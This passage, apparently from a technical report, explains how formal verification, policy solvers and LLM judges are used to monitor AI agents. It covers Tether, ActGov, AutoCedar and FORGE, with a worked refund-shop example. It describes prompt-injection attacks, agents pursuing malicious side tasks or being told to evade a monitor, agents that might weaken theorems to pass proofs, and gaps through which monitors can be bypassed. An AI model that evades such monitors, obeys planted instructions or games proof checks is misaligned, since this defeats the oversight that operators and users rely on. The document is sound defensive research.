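Now suppose the monitor includes the running total and allows the refund only if *u + x* ≤ 500. Approvals and approved refunds don't change *u*. An unapproved refund changes *u* to *u + x*, which the monitor has just checked is at most 500. The step check therefore succeeds for every action, and the invariant holds throughout every session. The argument is just as short however many calls the agent makes. It also doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its calls, so it still applies if the shop switches to another language model or an attacker takes over the agent.

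The proof assumes that the monitor finishes one call before checking the next, since otherwise *u* could go stale. Negative refunds are also still a problem. After a refund of −800 euros, the agent could pay out 1,300 euros without approval, and the invariant would still hold.

### When the invariant is true but the proof fails

An invariant that passes both checks is called inductive. The invariants people care about are seldom inductive, according to *Using TLC to Check Inductive Invariance* (2018) by Leslie Lamport, who designed TLA+, a widely used language for describing systems mathematically.

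A small change to the refund monitor shows the difficulty. Instead of looking up the total, the monitor now stores the session's remaining allowance, *a*, which starts at 500. It allows an unapproved refund of *x* if *x* ≤ *a*, then subtracts *x* from *a*. All refund amounts are positive.

No session can exceed 500 euros under this design either, but the step check fails. In the state *u* = 400, *a* = 500, the invariant *u* ≤ 500 holds and the monitor allows a refund of 400, which raises *u* to 800. No session reaches this state, because every refund that raises *u* lowers *a* by the same amount. But the step check covers every state that satisfies the invariant, reachable or not.

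The remedy is strengthening, which means adding conditions that exclude such states until the step check succeeds. Here this will do:

*u + a = 500 and a ≥ 0.*

At the start, *u* + *a* = 0 + 500 = 500. A refund adds *x* to *u* and subtracts *x* from *a*, so the sum stays the same, and *a* can't fall below zero because *x* was at most *a*. The strengthened invariant is therefore inductive. It implies the invariant the shop wanted, since *u* equals 500 minus *a* and *a* is never negative.

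A failed step check can therefore mean that the rule has a gap, as with the limit per call, or that the rule is fine but the proof needs a stronger invariant. To tell which, someone has to find out whether any real run reaches the state in the counterexample.

A later change to the program can make the proof out of date. Suppose a programmer adds a restart function that sets *a* back to 500 in the middle of a session. The agent can pay 400 euros, wait for a restart and pay 400 more. The proof covered only the actions in the formal model, and "restart" wasn't one of them. If the programmer adds "restart" to the model, its step check fails, because a restart after the first payment makes *u + a* equal 900.

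In larger systems, strengthening the invariant can take up most of the work. *Formalising CXL Cache Coherence* (2024), which concerns a standard for connecting processors with memory and other devices, describes the proof as a table with a row for each condition in the invariant and a column for each rule by which the system can change state. If a cell fails, the researchers add a condition to exclude the bad state. That adds a row of new cells, some of which may fail and require further conditions. Proving that the invariant implied the property they wanted was comparatively easy.

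Language models can help guess the extra conditions. In *Large Lemma Miners* (2025), they propose conditions for hardware designs. A solver accepts a set of them only if it passes the start and step checks, so a bad suggestion wastes time but can't lead to a false proof.

Agents can also write whole proofs for Lean, the proof-checking program that AWS uses in Greenlight. An agent under pressure to succeed might make the theorem easier or assume what it was supposed to prove. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) guards against both. The agent may fill in only the proof, the theorem must stay byte-for-byte identical, and the proof may use no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard ones. The researchers then have every accepted proof checked again from scratch. These checks remove the need to trust the agent, but someone still has to read the theorem to confirm that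 it states the right property. In one example, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote about 150 lines in roughly two minutes and needed three official checks to get them accepted.

### Searching the states instead

Model checking is the main alternative to induction. A program called a model checker starts from the initial state of the formal model, finds every reachable state and tests the invariant in each. The invariant needs no strengthening, because the checker never tests unreachable states. If the checker finds a violation, it returns the run that leads there. Amazon's DynamoDB team checked its corrected design this way.

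If the shop pays refunds in whole euros, the running total under the correct monitor has only 501 possible values. A model checker can visit them all, and the result is as good as a proof.

Most systems have too many states to check one by one, or infinitely many, so engineers check a smaller version of the system or only runs up to a certain length. Suppose the shop lowers its limit to 50 euros per call but again forgets to check the running total. Ten refunds of 50 euros total 500 euros, which the invariant allows, and an eleventh breaks it. A search of all runs with up to ten calls therefore misses the fault. The step check catches it immediately, because *u* = 500 satisfies the invariant but no longer does after one more refund of 50 euros.

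A model checker can also do the step check, but it has to start from every state that satisfies the invariant, including states that no run reaches. Lamport tried this with TLC, the model checker for TLA+, on his bakery algorithm, which makes processes take turns using numbered tickets. With three processes and ticket numbers from 0 to 4, there were about 16 trillion combinations of values to consider. An ordinary search of the reachable states took a laptop about ten minutes.

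So Lamport had TLC start from a random sample of states instead. This exposed errors in three of his old specifications, whose invariants he had believed to be inductive. The method is good at finding mistakes, but as he points out, a search that finds no error doesn't prove that an invariant is inductive.

A Lean proof avoids the enumeration by treating *u* and *x* as symbols, much as the proof above did. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) uses Lean on protocols that keep several computers in agreement, because testing cannot cover every order in which events can happen, while a Lean proof covers every run that the formal model allows. In that paper, an agent writes both the formal model of each new protocol and the proof, while experts fix in advance the property it has to prove.

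### ActGov: no update without the solver's consent

Any change to a policy could break an invariant that the old version preserved. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) runs a solver on each drafted policy before it takes effect.

ActGov describes every proposed tool call with a fixed set of fields, each with a short list of possible values. One field records whether the action sends data outside, another whether the user's task permits the tool, and another whether an address came from the user or from untrusted content such as an email. The policy's rules refer only to these fields.

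A language model drafts the rules from tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and records of earlier failures. For each security requirement, the solver Z3 then looks for a solution to this formula:

*the field values are valid, and the policy gives them this verdict, and the verdict breaks the requirement.*

The shop could require, for instance, that the policy never allow an unapproved refund when the field "would exceed session limit" is "yes". If Z3 finds a counterexample to a requirement, the language model has to revise the rules. A version can go into use only if no requirement has a counterexample, and in the main experiments a person also reviewed the rules.

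Each of these queries concerns a single decision, so there is no induction over traces. Past events are represented only by fields such as "an earlier transfer was already allowed", and Z3 takes the values of these fields as given. A language model fills in some of them, including where an address came from. It can only choose from the list, which limits the possible errors, but it can still choose the wrong value.

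Zhang and colleagues write that a clean result from Z3 guarantees the absence of "exploitable loopholes", but the guarantee covers only loopholes that break one of the stated requirements. In their tests on AgentDyn, a benchmark of long tasks with planted instructions, the language model DeepSeek-v4-pro carried out 8.6% of the attacks without a defence and 0.7% with ActGov. The few attacks that succeeded against ActGov did so even though the policy had passed every query. On the simpler AgentDojo tasks, no attack succeeded.

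The solver also can't check whether a policy suits the work. DeepSeek-v4-pro completed 77% of AgentDyn's tasks when nobody attacked it, and 60% with ActGov. With a policy developed for AgentDojo, it completed only 10%, though no attack succeeded.

### Tether: labels that travel with the data

A proof about sequences of actions needs a formal model of how each action changes the state. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) provides such a model for agents that type commands into a computer's terminal. Most of the team works at Google DeepMind or Google.

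Terminal commands are harder to check than refund(A17, 800). A command may do no more than start a script, and its text doesn't show which files the script will read or which websites it will contact. Tether therefore runs the command first and decides afterwards whether to keep the results:

1. The command runs in a disposable layer on top of the computer's files, so the real files don't change. A proxy holds its outgoing network requests.
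2. Tether records the command's system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file.
3. It translates these into abstract actions, of which there are eleven kinds, such as read, write, copy and upload.
4. The monitor checks each abstract action against the policy. The proxy forwards a network request only if the policy permits everything the command has done so far.
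5. At the end, Tether makes the changes to files permanent if the policy permitted every action, and otherwise throws them away.

The monitor's state consists mainly of labels. Each file has a confidentiality level (Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret) and an integrity level (Trusted or Untrusted). The agent's context, meaning everything it has read so far, has both levels too. The user chooses the starting labels, and the abstract actions update them:

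- Reading a file raises the context's label to the file's, if the file's is higher.
- Writing to a file raises the file's label to the context's, if the context's is higher.
- Copying a file gives the copy at least the original's label and doesn't change the context's.
- Uploading a file changes no labels, but the policy can check them first.

(Untrusted counts as higher than Trusted, and the two levels move separately.)

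Suppose the shop's agent sends a status report to a supplier. The customer list, customers.csv, is Sensitive, and one rule permits uploads of Public files only.

| Command | Label of report.txt before | Verdict | Label of report.txt after |
|---|---|---|---|
| upload report.txt | Public | allow | Public |
| copy customers.csv to report.txt | Public | allow | Sensitive |
| upload report.txt | Sensitive | block | Sensitive |

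The same upload gets two verdicts because the label moved with the data, as it would through any number of copies. Dogwood, AWS's language for rules that depend on past events, keeps a log of events but no labels. Sistla and colleagues show that it needs one rule to catch a single copy, a second to catch a copy of a copy, and another for each further copy in the chain. A single broad rule could catch them all, but it would also block harmless uploads.

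Once the agent has read customers.csv, Tether treats anything the agent writes as at least Sensitive. A plain copy never passes the file's contents through the agent's context, so the agent can back up the customer list and still send its report.

### Seven invariants for traces of any length

The team's policy has 24 rules, in four groups that must all permit an action. Reading 24 rules doesn't make it obvious what they add up to, so the researchers stated seven invariants and proved them in Lean:

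- If the context contains nothing Secret at the start, Secret data never enters it.
- Once the agent has read Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data, it can't gain administrator rights.
- The agent can't change protected system files, apart from listed exceptions.
- Once it has read Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data, most of those exceptions no longer apply.
- Secret data never leaves the local network, and Sensitive data goes no further than the application's own services.
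- Nothing goes to a host on the blocklist.
- If the task comes with a list of permitted hosts, the agent contacts no others outside the local network and the application's services.

The proof of the invariant about Secret data begins with the claim that the context's label is at most Sensitive. This holds at the start by assumption. Of the eleven abstract actions, only reading a file and receiving data from the network change the context's label. The policy has a rule for each that denies it if the source is Secret. The new label is therefore the higher of two labels that are both at most Sensitive, so the step check succeeds.

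That proof covers labels, but the invariant is about data. If a file containing a Secret password were labeled Public, the context's label would stay low while the agent read the password. To exclude this state, the proof needs a stronger invariant, that the Secret label has gone wherever Secret data has gone. The step check then has to confirm this for all eleven actions.

A language model searched for the proofs, and Lean checked them. The resulting theorem holds for every starting state and every finite sequence of abstract actions that the policy allows.

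### What the theorem leaves to trust

The theorem covers abstract actions, but an agent types commands, which Tether has to translate into those actions. If the translation misses that customers.csv was copied into report.txt, then report.txt keeps the label Public and the monitor allows the upload. The theorem still holds for the actions the monitor received. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that every safety proof is a proof about a formal model of execution.

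Sistla and colleagues list Tether's trusted base as follows:

- the kernel, the core of the operating system
- the tracing of system calls
- the disposable file layer and the network proxy
- the translation of system calls into abstract actions
- Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime

The proof checker can itself have faults. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, Lean 4.32.1 fixed a checker fault that people had found with help from an OpenAI model, and version 4.34.0 fixed three more. An OpenAI agent had turned one of those three into two ways of proving a false statement. Anyone who can prove a false statement in Lean can then prove anything, including the safety of any policy. A fault like this doesn't make existing proofs wrong, but it is a good reason to recheck them with the repaired version.

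The starting labels also need care, because the team's policy treats a file that matches no labelling rule as Public and Trusted. If the shop labels customers.csv but forgets an old backup with another name, the agent may upload the backup without breaking any of the seven invariants.

The translation is the most intricate part of the trusted base, and it is deliberately conservative. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having passed between them, even if none did. This causes false alarms, but Tether does not miss violations as long as it detects every read and write.

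To test that proviso, the researchers generated random sequences of file operations whose correct translation they knew. They carried out each sequence in randomly chosen ways and compared Tether's verdicts and labels with the correct ones. They also told a language model to get past the monitor on ten tasks. The tests exposed gaps in the translation, which the researchers repaired. Over three versions of Tether, the language model's success rate fell from 40% to zero.

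Each gap had a definite cause that the team could fix permanently, whereas most changes to a prompt don't fix a problem for good. But, as with Anderson's tiger teams, failed attacks don't show that no gaps remain, so the ten tasks provide only evidence about the translation, not a proof like the one for the seven invariants.

### 344 attacks blocked

The researchers replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest (system administration) and LinuxArena (software engineering on realistic servers). In the harmful runs, an agent pursued a malicious side task alongside its assigned work. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in which a language model reviews each command. They tested Auto Mode once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy written into its instructions.

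| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Ordinary runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with the policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Auto Mode missed attacks inside scripts because the command line doesn't show what a script will do. It also allowed some requests to hosts that the policy didn't permit, even when it was given the policy. Its verdict on the same run could change between attempts.

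Most of Tether's advantage comes from MonitoringBenchHonest. On LinuxArena, Auto Mode with the policy caught 143 of 145 harmful runs. It blocked 1.7% of ordinary runs, while Tether blocked 5.0%.

Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 involved changes to protected files that the task hadn't asked for, and 7 involved undeclared hosts. The researchers think these 57 alarms were justified. The other 17 came from commands that incidentally accessed sensitive files, such as a search through the whole disk. Tether can't determine whether the agent used what the search opened.

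A rate of 4.7% could still be a nuisance, because attacks are rare in ordinary use and most blocks would be false alarms. The rate might also be higher elsewhere, because the team refined its policy on runs from these same benchmarks. Finally, a recorded agent can't react to a block, whereas a live one might find a permitted way to finish its task or another way to attack.

The 344 harmful runs are only those that were "in scope". The team left out runs that it couldn't replay to the end or whose outside services it couldn't imitate. It then kept only runs in which every action took place in the foreground and was of a kind that Tether can translate, which excluded runs with work by background processes or operations inside databases. This selection favours Tether in the comparison, since Auto Mode can at least attempt a verdict on the excluded runs.

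Tether can block background processes and database connections altogether, without translating what they do. By the team's count, this would let it intercept another 36.3% of runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% on LinuxArena. But an agent whose job is to update a database then couldn't do anything without asking someone.

Sistla and colleagues conclude that no formal monitor can give the verdict for 28.2% of runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena, because the verdict depends on what a text or program means. (They don't say clearly whether these are percentages of all the runs they could replay or only of those outside the main test.) Their example is an agent that puts malicious code into a file it has permission to edit. Every label is correct and every action is permitted. A stricter policy could forbid the edit, but the user may have asked the agent to edit that file.

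## How much of a written rulebook can be turned into formal rules?

Solvers and proof checkers work on formal rules, but companies usually start from a staff handbook, a contract or a page of instructions in ordinary language. A person or a language model first turns that text into exact conditions that a machine can check, such as "amount > 500". A solver's proof covers only those conditions, not the original text.

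### Rules about facts and rules about judgement

Suppose the shop's handbook contains six sentences about refunds:

| Sentence in the handbook | What a check would need |
|---|---|
| A refund above 500 euros needs a manager's approval. | the amount and the approval, both on record |
| Never refund more than the customer paid. | the refund and the price, both on record |
| Do not refund goods that the customer damaged. | the state of the goods, which nobody records |
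| Pay each household at most one goodwill refund a year. | who lives together, which nobody records |
| Pay compensation if a delivery was unreasonably late. | a view of what is reasonable |
| Decide unclear cases in the customer's interest. | a view of what is unclear, and of what is good for the customer |

A monitor can apply the first two sentences directly. Google has published a demonstration refund agent with this kind of limit. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes an attack in which a customer with a $149 order tells the agent to refund $10,000. A gateway outside the language model applies fixed transaction limits, so it can block the payment even if the customer has persuaded the agent to make it.

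The next two sentences are nearly as exact, but the shop lacks the facts needed to apply them. A warehouse worker could inspect each returned parcel and tick a box that a formal rule can read, but the inspection then becomes part of the trusted base. Households are harder to identify. The shop knows addresses, but if the formal rule treats each address as one household, the shop will turn away students who live in the same hall of residence but belong to different households.

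The last two sentences would remain open to interpretation even if the shop recorded everything, because two managers could look at the same late parcel and disagree. The shop could pick a number, such as five days, but that is a different rule and will sometimes be unreasonable. It could also let a person decide and have the monitor check only that they have done so. The approval rule already works this way, since no formula defines which large refunds are justified and the monitor checks only for a manager's approval.

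### Three rulebooks, rule by rule

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) similarly sorted the rules for three agents by whether they judged that ordinary code could enforce them. For example, code could compare a call's arguments with a database before the tool runs.

| Agent | Rules about the agent's behaviour | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 51 | 42 (82%) |
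| In-car voice assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records assistant | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| All three | 126 | 93 (74%) |

The airline's policy has 120 sentences, but 69 only give information or make demands that the agent's behaviour can't meet. Of the 93 enforceable rules, 88 need only simple checks, fixed confirmation steps or standard replies. The other five require remembering earlier actions or tracking data, the features that make Dogwood and Tether complicated.

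The other 33 rules concern things like tone, made-up information, the order of topics in a conversation, and common sense. One airline rule, "Do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it", requires somebody to decide what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest a version that code can enforce, which blocks compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A customer who writes "I'd like something for the night I spent at the airport" would then get nothing. They present this as a trade-off for each company to weigh, which seems right, though few airlines would choose this version.

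The 74% rate is probably too high for a typical rulebook. The researchers reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents and found that 49 contain no rules. Another 19 give only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the term. Only seven contain rules precise enough to check. Two of the three rulebooks came from those seven, and GPT-5.2 wrote most of the third after the researchers asked it for verifiable rules. However, the researchers call their rate a lower bound because they may have overlooked ways to enforce some of the 33.

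They also hoped to write rules for benchmarks that lacked them by working backwards from the answers marked as correct. This often failed because the answers were inconsistent. For example, a benchmark for sales agents has two almost identically worded questions about whether a sales lead counts as qualified. The agent is supposed to refuse one as a breach of privacy and answer the other. No sensible formal rule can reproduce both verdicts. A company extracting rules from its staff's past decisions could run into the same problem.

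Even a rule about recorded facts can fail if a fact comes from an unreliable source. The airline's original cancellation tool takes only a ticket number. To enforce the rule that customers may cancel only their own tickets, the researchers added a customer number, which the check compares with the ticket's owner. But the agent supplies that number, so if it can look up the owner, it can enter the owner's number and cancel a stranger's ticket. The login system should supply the number instead.

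### From a medical policy to Cedar

The medical policy has 88 rules, of which Hong and colleagues considered 34 enforceable. They wrote checks for 23 of those 34, and the benchmark's tools already applied another. The remaining ten needed medical knowledge that the team didn't have, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, tried to cover more of the policy by having language models translate it into Cedar. Their pipeline has four steps:

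1. A program builds a Cedar schema from the definitions of the agent's tools.
2. Gemini 3 Pro reads the policy, the agent's instructions and the schema, and writes Cedar rules.
3. Cedar's own tools reject rules that have faulty syntax, use unknown fields, can never match or contradict each other. Gemini gets the errors back and can retry up to three times.
4. A second language model compares the meaning of the rules with the original text.

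The paper calls the results "formally verified policies", but the deterministic checks in step 3 can't test whether a rule matches the sentence it came from. Only step 4 tests this, and it relies on a language model's judgment.

The published Cedar rules cover parts of four of the written policy's eight sections. The other four, on matters such as how the agent presents itself and frames clinical reasoning, have no Cedar rules. The translation also omits individual rules such as "don't assume missing details" and "don't claim success without checking". All of these depend on the meaning of what the agent writes, so another program would have to judge the text before Cedar could enforce them. The Cedar policy allows everything that no rule forbids, so the monitor doesn't block violations of the omitted rules.

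Some rules changed on the way into Cedar:

- "Retrieve only what's needed" became a limit of 50 records per query. The authors chose the number.
- The rule that patient data may serve only patient care became a check that the call's "purpose" field contains the words "patient care". The agent fills in that field.
- Before a prescription, the user must confirm a review of the patient's allergies. A program outside Cedar decides whether this has happened by searching the user's messages for words such as "checked", "reviewed" and "none". If the search ignores negation, "I haven't checked her allergies" would count as a confirmation.

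For a fairer comparison with the earlier study, the researchers also had Claude Opus 4.7 copy further checks from Hong and colleagues' code. One blocks any service request, such as a referral, whose priority isn't "stat", medical shorthand for "immediately". But the policy forbids the agent from marking a request stat unless the user has called it urgent, and a second Cedar rule enforces that. A routine referral therefore gets through only if it specifies no priority. Step 3 can't reject the pair as contradictory, because some requests still satisfy both rules. The copied rule fired 280 times in the tests.

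For those tests, Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of the medical agent. In one set of 300 ordinary tasks, the Cedar policy blocked 173 runs (58%), while Hong and colleagues' 23 checks had found violations in 23%. Mondl and colleagues attribute the difference to their broader coverage of the written policy. That may be part of the reason, but they don't report how many blocks were correct. The Cedar policy blocked 79 of the 84 runs that tried to change a patient's record and 94 of the 216 that didn't.

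On tasks designed to provoke violations, it stopped every run that tried to change a record, but a one-line policy forbidding all changes would have done the same. For agents that used plain web requests instead of purpose-built tools, the block rate was lower than the earlier violation rate, although the paper describes it as consistently higher. The block rate was 30% against a violation rate of 39% on ordinary tasks, and 72% against 78% on the tasks designed to provoke violations.

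### AutoCedar: a target before the policy

A solver can help with translation if somebody first states formally what the policy must achieve. AutoCedar, which checks a policy against a ceiling, also helps write the ceiling. It splits the source text into sentences, and a language model turns each requirement into a small Cedar condition. A reviewer sees each condition in plain English next to the sentence it came from, and approves or rejects it. The system then combines the approved conditions into floors (requests the policy must allow) and ceilings, and keeps them fixed while a language model writes the policy.

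The reviewer also has to approve the schema's vocabulary, where mistakes are easy to miss. In *AutoCedar*'s example, a musician shares an album online, and band members may download the tracks. A correct schema links the album to its own band. If the schema instead gives each user a role called "band member", members of any band can download the album. No later check can detect this mistake, because every later check uses the same vocabulary.

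When a draft policy fails, the system tells the language model whether to tighten or loosen it, and gives a counterexample if the solver has found one. The researchers measured how much this helps on 100 tasks with ready-made floors and ceilings:

| What the language model received | Tasks solved | Average faults left |
|---|---|---|
| Description and schema, one attempt | 85 | 15.58 |
| The same with the target, one attempt | 84 | 0.27 |
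| The solver's raw messages, repeated attempts | 94 | 0.10 |
| AutoCedar's full feedback, repeated attempts | 100 | 0.00 |

With full feedback, two language models solved all 221 tasks in the benchmark. So once a correct target exists, writing a policy that matches it is nearly a solved problem, at least for tasks like these.

A second experiment tested the target itself by comparing AutoCedar's policies with 200 reference policies the researchers had built. A language model rewrote each reference as an organisation might express it. Given that text and the correct schema, AutoCedar produced an equivalent policy in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same language model wrote policies directly. Three runs didn't finish.

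In the other 19 cases, AutoCedar produced a policy that passed every check but was wrong because the target contained an error. In 17 of them, the floor included requests that the reference policy denies, so the solver would have rejected any policy that correctly denied them. The researchers acknowledge that their rewritten texts are more explicit than real documents, so real documents could well cause more errors.

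The specification thus comes from whoever approves the conditions. In AutoCedar, that can be a person or a second language model, but the researchers haven't yet evaluated the system with human reviewers.

The researchers also tested both methods on three sets of existing requirements documents, for a course registration system, a conference system and a medical records system. AutoCedar's schemas could express 270 of 316 test requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. Direct generation could express 253 and decided 109 correctly. The other 46 requests in AutoCedar's test depended on something missing from its vocabulary, which the researchers attributed partly to unclear or inconsistent source texts.

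### The monitor inherits the error

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, universities and other organisations, argues that monitors outside the language model should enforce an agent's rules. It concedes that enforcing a formal policy doesn't show that the policy captures what people meant.

The paper defines a translation as correct if the original text and the formal policy give the same verdict in every situation the system can reach. A solver can check whether two Cedar policies agree in this way, but it can't check a handbook against a Cedar policy, because the handbook has no exact meaning to put into a formula. Any automatic comparison requires interpreting the text, so its result is only probable.

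Words such as "sensitive" are also hard to formalize. A formal policy can include a field called "sensitive", but somebody has to decide which data get that label, and the answer may depend on the situation. The paper therefore treats reliable translation as an open research problem. It calls for translators with a bound on how far the policy can differ from the text, but identifies none that has one.

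### Can people, old records or stricter wording catch the errors?

People are often better at judging a case than a formula. A manager who overlooks a fault in a Cedar rule might immediately object to "a premium customer gets 501 euros back without approval". But a solver produces such a case only when it has two formal statements to compare. If both contain the same misreading, it finds no counterexample, as in AutoCedar's 19 failures. The shop could have two people translate the handbook independently, then use the solver to look for refunds that one version permits and the other denies. This would expose every difference between the versions but miss any mistake that both translators made.

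A little evidence suggests that people can use concrete cases to compare policies. In the AutoCedar study, 14 participants saw requests alongside extracts from two anonymous policies and said which policy handled each request better. They chose AutoCedar's in 82 of 98 answers, often because the other policy lacked a condition that the request called for. The study didn't test whether they would have noticed a missing condition if they had seen only one policy.

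Replaying past calls takes less imagination. The shop runs last year's refunds through the new policy and reviews every verdict that differs from what staff did. Greenlight offers this kind of preview. Google plans a similar feature for its Agent Anomaly Detection service that will let users test their own rules on past traffic, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (2026).

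A replay is good at finding rules that are too strict but much worse at finding rules that are too loose. A hospital that replayed its records through Mondl and colleagues' policy would see at once that the policy blocked almost all changes to patient files. But if staff always asked a manager before paying a refund of more than 500 euros, last year's records contain no unapproved refunds above that limit. A policy that mistakenly set the limit at 5000 would produce the same results on those records, so the replay would miss an error that an attacker could exploit.

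Old records may also lack the facts that a new rule needs. When Hong and colleagues applied their checks to calls made with the airline's original tools, the customer number was missing. They had to go back to just before each call and prompt the language model again, this time with a field for the number. For GPT-5, 10% of the airline tasks remained undecided.

The shop could instead restrict the language of the handbook. If managers may write only sentences of the form "The agent may refund an order if [field] is at most [number]", a simple program can translate them without guessing. "Unreasonably late" doesn't fit the form, so someone has to decide what it means before the agent starts work. But the managers must then translate their own rules into this form, and they can still enter a wrong limit, such as 5000. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* leaves open whether restrictions on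 the source text can make the comparison with the policy reliable enough. Clear prose alone doesn't seem to be enough, since AutoCedar got about one target in ten wrong on text more explicit than most handbooks.

### A language model as the judge

The shop could also skip the translation and let a language model apply the handbook as written. Google offers this in preview as "semantic governance policies", which Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes. Before each tool call runs, a separate language model checks that it fits what the user requested and complies with rules that the company's lawyers or compliance staff have written in plain language. If the call fails either test, it doesn't run and the agent receives a denial message.

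In Google's example, a finance agent can search files, send email and delete drafts. Its one rule is that quarterly results can go only to company addresses until they are officially announced. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and blocks one to an outside investor. When the agent reads a document with a hidden instruction to delete some drafts, the judge blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it.

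A formal rule could check the address and the date, but not whether an email contains unreleased results. To be safe, it would have to block all email to outsiders until the announcement, while the judge can let harmless emails through. The judge can also apply "unreasonably late" to a parcel held up by a strike, a case nobody thought of when writing the handbook. By Sistla and colleagues' count, the verdict on more than a fifth of the runs they classified depended on what a text or program means.

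Google acknowledges that the judge's verdicts may vary, and advises companies to try the policies in a dry run first and use them alongside other controls. The judge can apply a rule that depends on the date of the announcement only if someone has written that date into the agent's instructions. The judge also doesn't evaluate responses that the agent's language model streams (sends piece by piece), so a company that relies on it has to turn streaming off or accept that the judge won't check those responses.

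A judge and a mistranslated rule fail differently. The policy with the 5000 in it wrongly allows every unapproved refund from 501 to 5,000 euros. A judge might be right about almost all of these refunds but wrong about a few. Suppose, as an invented figure, that it wrongly allows 2% of forbidden requests, independently each time. A customer who tries 50 times then succeeds with a probability of

*1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.*

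The shop can limit the number of attempts, but a skilled attacker may not need many. The language model acting as judge reads the conversation, including whatever the customer has written to influence it. For this reason, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that a language model shouldn't be the final authority on protected actions. A Cedar rule that compares two numbers can't be swayed by how a customer words a request.

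The two methods work well together. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes combining them in Gemini, where the component that checks commands and scripts has a fast path based on fixed rules and a slower review by a language model. The shop could let a judge decide whether a late delivery deserves compensation, while a formal rule caps compensation at 50 euros per order to limit the loss if a customer persuades the judge to approve an undeserved payment.

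## Do deterministic checks reduce rule-breaking by agents in experiments?

An exact rule in a monitor is worth having only if agents would otherwise break it and the monitor doesn't stop too much good work. A proof can't establish either condition, so several teams have run the same agents with and without deterministic checks. Most of these agents were live, so they could react when a check blocked an action, unlike the recorded agents in Tether's test.

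### Airline agents whose mistakes raise no error

Reddy and colleagues tested their gates on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, a public benchmark for customer-service agents. One language model plays the customer and another acts as the agent. The benchmark then checks whether the airline's database ends in the right state. The agent's instructions include the airline's policy, but its booking tools don't enforce it, so a forbidden cancellation goes through if the agent attempts it.

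Without gates, an agent built on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, succeeded in 29.6% of 250 runs. In 78% of the failures, the database was wrong although no tool had reported an error. With four gates in front of the tools, the agent succeeded in 42.0% of runs. The researchers repeated the experiment with new random seeds and three times as many runs, and got similar success rates of 30.8% without gates and 43.1% with them.

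Blocking calls helps an agent finish more tasks because some mistakes can't be undone. If the agent wrongly cancels a booking, the run has failed whatever it does next. When a gate stops the cancellation and returns the reason, the agent can still do what the policy permits. The agent was also more consistent with gates. It got 26% of tasks right in all five attempts, compared with 8% without them.

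Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something. Success on these rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. The gates helped most in a task where the customer gives false information to obtain a forbidden cancellation. Agents with gates handled it correctly in 16 of 16 runs, and agents without them in at most 1 of 16. The cancellation gate reads the booking record, so what the customer says doesn't affect whether it blocks the cancellation.

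The cancellation gate accounts for nearly all of the improvement. When the researchers removed the gates one at a time, success fell only without the cancellation gate and rose without any of the others. They also audited 320 blocks made by five gates, including the cancellation gate and one they left out of the final set, and found about one in five wrong. The true error rate may be higher, because the audit counts a block as correct whenever the benchmark's reference solution lacks the blocked call, even if the airline's policy would have permitted it.

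GPT-5.2, a stronger language model, also broke rules. The gates blocked at least one call in 43 of 250 runs, and the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. The researchers didn't repeat this test, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

A different team's test provides better evidence for GPT-5.2. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* presents a monitor called FORGE and tests it on the same benchmark's 50 airline tasks. The team translated the airline's written policy into formal rules and kept the written version in the agent's instructions both with and without FORGE. With FORGE, the success rate rose from 63.0% to 77.5% for GPT-5.2 and from 78.5% to 86.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, it fell from 82.5% to 81.0%, a difference of three runs in 200. Here too, the average gain came from cases where the monitor blocked something.

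On the benchmark's 114 retail tasks, FORGE raised average success only from 86.3% to 87.4%. The retail tools already reject many forbidden calls, so a monitor has fewer left to block. Reddy and colleagues tried gates on eight retail tasks, and success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could again be due to chance. They attribute most of the fall to a bug in their own gates, which blocked corrected calls that the tools would have accepted.

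### Rules about what led to an action

FORGE's rules can also refer to provenance, meaning the earlier messages, tool results and approvals that may have influenced an action. FORGE records each event as a point in a graph and draws an arrow from it to every later event it may have influenced. The rules are in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. For the shop, a few of them might be:

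```
Tainted(x) :- FromOutside(x).
Tainted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
Deny(x)    :- EmailToSupplier(x), Tainted(x), UsesCustomerData(x).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if". The second rule can apply to its own results, so it follows a chain of any length. If a stranger's email influenced one agent's summary, and that summary influenced a second agent's message to a supplier, the message is tainted. The third rule blocks the message if it also draws on customer data.

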